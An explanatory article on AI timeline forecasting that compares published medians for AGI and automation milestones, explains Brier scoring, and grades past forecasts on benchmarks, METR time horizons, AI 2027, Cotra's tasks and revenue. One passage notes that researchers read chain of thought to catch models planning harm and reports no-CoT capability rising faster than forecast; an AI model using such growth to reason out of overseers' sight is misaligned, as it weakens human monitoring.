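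AI timelines are hard for bots for two other reasons. Many of the forecasts are conditional, for example on no slowdown, and when the Forecasting Research Institute tested models about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on unconditional ones. Timelines also extend years ahead, whereas the tournaments score questions that resolve within months. Astral Codex Ten reports that telling a model to adopt a fast-timelines view doesn't help, because the model just raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what the view implies.

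Models may also repeat what people have already published. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) put the AI Impacts question about human extinction or similar disempowerment to 241 models from 33 developers. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among the researchers who answered the same question. The models mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Their answers are therefore far from 241 independent opinions. A model that gives a date for AGI may well be repeating published estimates too, in which case averaging that date with the surveys would count the surveys twice.

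### The spread of current estimates

The table lists medians by the date they give. The entries for Kokotajlo, Lifland, Greenblatt and Erdil are their own forecasts.

| Date of answers | Who | Milestone | Conditions | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | no substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | development as fast as is technically feasible | November 2027 |
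| April–May 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | 80% success on 8-hour software tasks | METR's benchmark | 2028 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus, about 1,800 people | weakly general AI | one system meets all four criteria | August 2028 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | development as fast as is technically feasible | January 2030 |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | 80% success on 8-hour software tasks | METR's benchmark | 2030 |
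| October 2026 | 103 researchers, Cybernews poll | AI as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | none stated | three to five years away |
| March 2026 | Greenblatt | AI R&D parity | none stated | early 2031 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus, about 1,900 people | general AI system | includes robotics | October 2032 |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP public | 80% success on 8-hour software tasks | METR's benchmark | 2037 |
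| November 2026 | Erdil | full automation | none stated | 2040 |
| December 2024 | AI Impacts survey | machines better and cheaper at every task | feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it | 2042 |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | AGI | most of the panel agrees before 2100 | 2047 |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | AGI | most of the panel agrees before 2100 | 2050 |
| December 2024 | AI Impacts survey | every occupation automatable | feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it | 2098 |

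Most of the 71-year range in the medians comes from differences between the milestones. AI Impacts drew its answers of 2042 and 2098 from the same group of researchers in the same month, so different information about AI can't explain the 56-year gap. The LEAP experts who gave 2050 for AGI also gave 2030 for eight-hour software tasks, so their AGI date isn't evidence that they would reject an early date for Automated Coder, which the survey didn't ask about.

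Forecasts differ less when people answer the same question, but the gaps are still large enough to matter. Superforecasters' and the public's forecasts for eight-hour tasks are nine years apart. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for Automated Coder are 26 months apart, even though they use the same definition and model. Lifland and colleagues trace much of the disagreement in time-horizon forecasts to how far people expect growth in horizons to outpace an exponential as effective compute increases. More careful definitions won't settle that disagreement, or the one between Kokotajlo and Erdil about whether AI progress will run away before 2029.

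Part of the spread comes from the age of the answers, since nobody in the AI Impacts survey or the eighth LEAP wave had seen GPT-6 Astra or METR's report on Anthropic. Experts in both surveys might give earlier dates now, but the LEAP panel's small revisions over the previous nine months suggest that most wouldn't move from 2050 to anywhere near 2027. The eight-hour question is the earliest test of who is right. Naam's conversion from the Epoch Capabilities Index suggests that OpenAI's best models already had an 80% horizon of about nine hours in autumn 2026. If METR's own measurements confirm that, the superforecasters' median will have been more than a year too late and the experts' more than three years too late.

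## How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI progress. In 2021, a group of professional forecasters expected the best AI model to score 12.7% on a set of competition maths problems by June 2022, but it scored 50.3%. In April 2025, *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%.

### Scoring a probability

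The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (p − o)².

Lower scores are better. In January 2026, Cotra gave an 80% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Several AI systems got full marks in July, so she scored (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If no AI had solved that problem, she would have scored 0.64. Someone who answered 50% would have scored 0.25 either way.

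Like the logarithmic rule on Metaculus, the Brier score gives forecasters no reason to report a probability they don't believe. If Cotra believed the probability was 80%, her expected score was 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16. Answering 60% or 100% would have worsened it to 0.20.

One good score can easily be luck, so the average over many forecasts matters more. Many AI forecasts give a median for some number, such as a benchmark score, without a probability to put in the formula. The best way to check these is to see whether results fall above and below the medians about equally often, and whether 80% intervals contain the result about 80% of the time.

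### Benchmark scores

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned the 2021 forecasts from Hypermind, a forecasting company. The maths problems came from a benchmark called MATH, on which the best score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected models to reach about 50% in 2025, and Google's Minerva model reached that score three years early. In the same tournament, they overestimated progress on a test of how well image classifiers recognise deliberately altered pictures.

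A later group of forecasters did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses 421 responses to a survey about AI progress in 2025. Most respondents had found the survey through social media or an AI newsletter, and half of the group expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
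|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |

OpenAI's o3 raised several of the starting scores while the survey was open. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was about 30% too low before o3 and 10% too high afterwards, so forecasters slightly overreacted to the new model. On Cybench, many expected companies to withhold high scores because these could suggest that their models were dangerous.

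The SWE-bench forecasts were too high partly because the benchmark was faulty. Epoch AI doubted this, since the analyses it knew of found errors in only 5% to 10% of tasks. OpenAI's audit found errors in about 16%, so a model that hasn't memorized answers can score at most roughly 84%. Both the survey's 88% and *AI 2027*'s 85% are above that limit. But the best score in mid-2025 was nine points below the limit, so *AI 2027* would have been too optimistic anyway.

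Some respondents also gave 80% intervals for the benchmarks and for two questions about AI companies' revenue and public opinion. About 77% of those intervals contained the result, which is good calibration overall, but only 58% of the revenue intervals contained it.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the benchmark scores about as well as people who expected such machines later. Accurate forecasts of next year's scores therefore don't help much in choosing between someone who expects full automation in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2045, since the two may agree about the scores but disagree about how much they matter.

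The LEAP experts were further off on at least one coding test. Their median forecast for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, was 14%, but the best result was 33%. The size of the error is uncertain because the benchmark's problems change over time, so the forecast and the result may refer to sets of different difficulty.

### Task lengths

Forecasts of METR's time horizon have mostly been too low, but few have formally resolved. In an informal poll in late 2025, when the longest measured 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, METR staff gave an average 68% chance that the horizon would exceed 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would exceed 32 hours. Those figures imply a median of a little over 20 hours, while doubling every seven months would have given only about 10. One reader objected that the staff's forecasts were far above the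 trend.

METR's result of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 makes the first forecast correct for practical purposes, with a Brier score of 0.10. The second will score 0.50 if a model passes 32 hours by the end of December and 0.08 if none does. Naam's rule of thumb put the 80% horizon of OpenAI's best models at about nine hours in the autumn. Mythos's 50% horizon was at least four times its 80% horizon, and if the same ratio holds for OpenAI's models, this rough conversion suggests a 50% horizon of about 36 hours or more. However, the poll was about METR's own measurements, and the staff saw about a 40% chance that the question would have no clear answer because METR lacked long enough tasks.

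In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) abandoned her January forecast after seven weeks. The forecast gave a median of 24 hours for the 50% horizon at the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. After Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she thought it no longer plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress, and she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. The January forecast may still prove more accurate than the revision, since Mythos's "at least 16 hours" is within her original range.

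The LEAP medians of 3 to 3.5 hours for the best 80% horizon at the end of 2026 look less likely to prove accurate, since Mythos had already passed or nearly reached them in May. Anthropic had announced Mythos before the survey opened, so the best horizon measured by then, which respondents used as their starting point, was about one doubling out of date.

Models' ability to solve problems without writing out their reasoning has grown much faster than forecast. Researchers track this ability partly because reading a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), is one way to notice that it is planning something harmful. *Think Fast*, which used data up to April 2026, gave a median forecast that the 50% horizon without written reasoning could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon in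 September 2026 at probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5 on the same benchmarks.

The estimate for Astra depends on an assumption about tasks that nobody tested. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, which left too few failures to fit a reliable curve. The short-answer tests alone gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, so the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This brought the horizon down to 19 minutes. One reader saw no good reason to assume that Astra would fail every two-hour task. Removing the saturated benchmarks instead gives 9 minutes. All three methods put Astra above 7 minutes, so that part of the forecast probably came true more than a year early. It is much less clear whether Astra has also passed 30 minutes.

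### AI 2027 after its first year

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario with events up to the end of 2025. For each quantitative prediction, the group calculated a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. It concluded that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. By the summer of 2026, it thought the pace was about 75%.

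| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | by October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The SWE-bench forecast was among the worst misses, because the score had risen only 2.5 points from 72% instead of the predicted 13 points. AI's contribution to software research was also behind schedule, mostly because the group had concluded that this contribution was smaller in early 2025 than the scenario assumed. Computing power was roughly on schedule.

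The 65% depends on how the group averaged its grades. The mean grade across individual predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%. The group preferred to weight each category equally because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power, and it cares more about what AI can do with that power. The grade for time horizons is also debatable. Progress on the 80% horizon was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the group's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in its published graph, which contained an error. The lower grade is the fair one for the published forecast, since readers had only the graph.

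At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 become 32 months, so the runaway progress described for 2027 would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. AI Futures Project moved those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. Progress sped up almost as soon as the group had published the grades. In April, it reported that coding agents had improved over the previous three to five months faster than it expected, and by November it thought AI's effect on the pace of research was ahead of the scenario.

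Time horizons are not ahead of *AI 2027*. To match the scenario's pace, the 80% horizon would have to reach about 120 hours (three working weeks) by the end of 2026 under the original model, or about a year under the newer one. Even Todd's estimate from Anthropic's capability index was only 30 to 40 hours. The scenario can therefore underestimate how much AI speeds up research while greatly overestimating how long a task AI can reliably finish.

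### Cotra's ten tasks

Benchmarks leave out most everyday work, so Cotra also made predictions about ordinary projects. In each of five areas, she named one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of 2026, and a harder one that she gave about a 20% chance. She scored the predictions on 13 August in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Area | 80% task | By August | 20% task | By August |
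|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | *Pokémon* as well as a typical ten-year-old | done | *Slay the Spire 2* as well as a top player with 50 hours' practice | not done |
| Logistics | a child's birthday party for about 20 | unclear | a wedding for 100 | not done |
| Video | a coherent four-minute film | close | a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | not done |
| Making games | a simple visual novel with two hours of play | probably done | a ten-hour text adventure as good as one she admires | not done |
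| Mathematics | the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | done | a paper fit for a top journal | ambiguous |

Several verdicts depend on how strictly one reads the task. Claude Opus 4.7 took months to finish *Pokémon Red*, although Claude Fable later finished *FireRed* in about 50 hours. In mathematics, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs that a computer could check. Cotra counted the journal task as achieved "in spirit", but others doubted that agents could explain the results well enough to write the paper.

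Planning a wedding is the clearest failure. Cotra had not heard of any wedding that an AI planned from start to finish, and she would have expected to, because there is money in automating the work. She blames agents' poor reliability and judgment. Even the children's party was uncertain, because she had no documented case of an agent doing the whole job, though every part of it seemed within AI's reach.

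Cotra concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, though the number of completed tasks alone doesn't support that. Her probabilities implied that AI would complete about three of the easier tasks and 0.6 of the harder ones by mid-August, assuming each task's chance of being completed was constant through the year. AI actually completed about three and one. Her impression comes mostly from mathematics, where AI was well ahead of her predictions, while logistics and video were roughly on track. She also warns that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI. Several people whose views she respects had told her earlier that the predictions were probably too optimistic about AI.

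### Revenue, research tasks and jobs

The 2025 survey's median forecast for AI revenue was too low. It put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at $16 billion at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Part of the error came from an old baseline. The survey gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, using an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, but the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Applying the forecast growth to the later figure would have given about $22 billion, so the old baseline explains roughly 40% of the gap. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was nearly fivefold in a year.

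Respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Those with the highest forecasts expected job losses and worries about AI safety to attract much more attention.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, mainly because they had underestimated how much a model could help a beginner make a weapon.

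The strongest recent case of overestimation concerns the long workplace tasks that Naam examines. In March, OpenAI's agents had completed only 23% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and 13% of those lasting four to eight hours. The company's success rates that month implied a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. By October, the same calculation gave a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours, more than double the March figure, but an 80% horizon of only 16 minutes.

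A forecast that agents would be much more useful under supervision by 2026 was right, but a forecast that they would reliably finish half a day's research by then was too early. The 80% figures are extrapolated to tasks shorter than the two ranges cover, so the 3-minute gain could easily be wrong. Results also varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

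In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists, who also talk to patients and colleagues, perform procedures and take responsibility for diagnoses. Hinton later said he had been thinking only about image analysis. He had treated one task as the whole job, and a forecaster who predicts the end of software engineering from coding scores could make the same mistake.

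### Whether the errors lean one way

More forecasts of benchmarks and task lengths were too low than too high, and some of the low ones missed by far more. The tendency to forecast too low was strongest in broad expert panels. Respondents to the 2025 survey, who follow AI closely and mostly expect fast progress, made benchmark forecasts that were nearly balanced between too low and too high, and *AI 2027* was too fast on most of its predictions for 2025. Forecasts of practical effects missed in both directions. Revenue exceeded expectations, while reliable long tasks, changes in public opinion and the replacement of radiologists came more slowly than predicted or haven't happened.

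Outdated baselines push forecasts too low, because a forecaster who starts from the best model of a few months ago has to predict progress that has already happened. This affected both the revenue question and the LEAP horizon question. Survey organisers can easily fix this by updating the starting values on the day the survey opens and mentioning any stronger model that a company has announced but nobody has measured.

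Checking forecasts before their deadline can make a well-calibrated forecaster seem to underestimate AI. Suppose such a forecaster gives each of ten tasks a 50% chance of being done by the end of December, and AI will do five of them, spread evenly over the year. By August it has done three. Those three forecasts have resolved, all as successes, but the five failures won't count until December. Someone who looks only at resolved forecasts would conclude that she underestimates AI. This problem applies to every 2026 forecast here and to the forecast of 7 minutes without written reasoning. It doesn't apply to the 2025 survey or the grading of *AI 2027*, where forecasts were checked after the year was over, and those two contain more of the overestimates.

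Forecasts that drew attention are not a random sample. A precise and alarming date is more likely to get press coverage than a vague or distant one, and forecasters are more likely to revisit a prediction when events make it look interesting. With thousands of people naming dates, a few will also be right by luck, and readers will remember those. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, became famous for predicting artificial general intelligence by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of its major predictions: three are on track, one is clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two are open and two are too early to judge. Nobody has written a similar scorecard for most of the little-read essays from 2024.

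A fixed list of predictions avoids some of this selection. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following year's edition grades them all. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed. The report's team still chooses the questions and grades its own predictions. It also gives no probabilities, so the 48% success rate could reflect good calibration on hard questions or overconfidence on easy ones.
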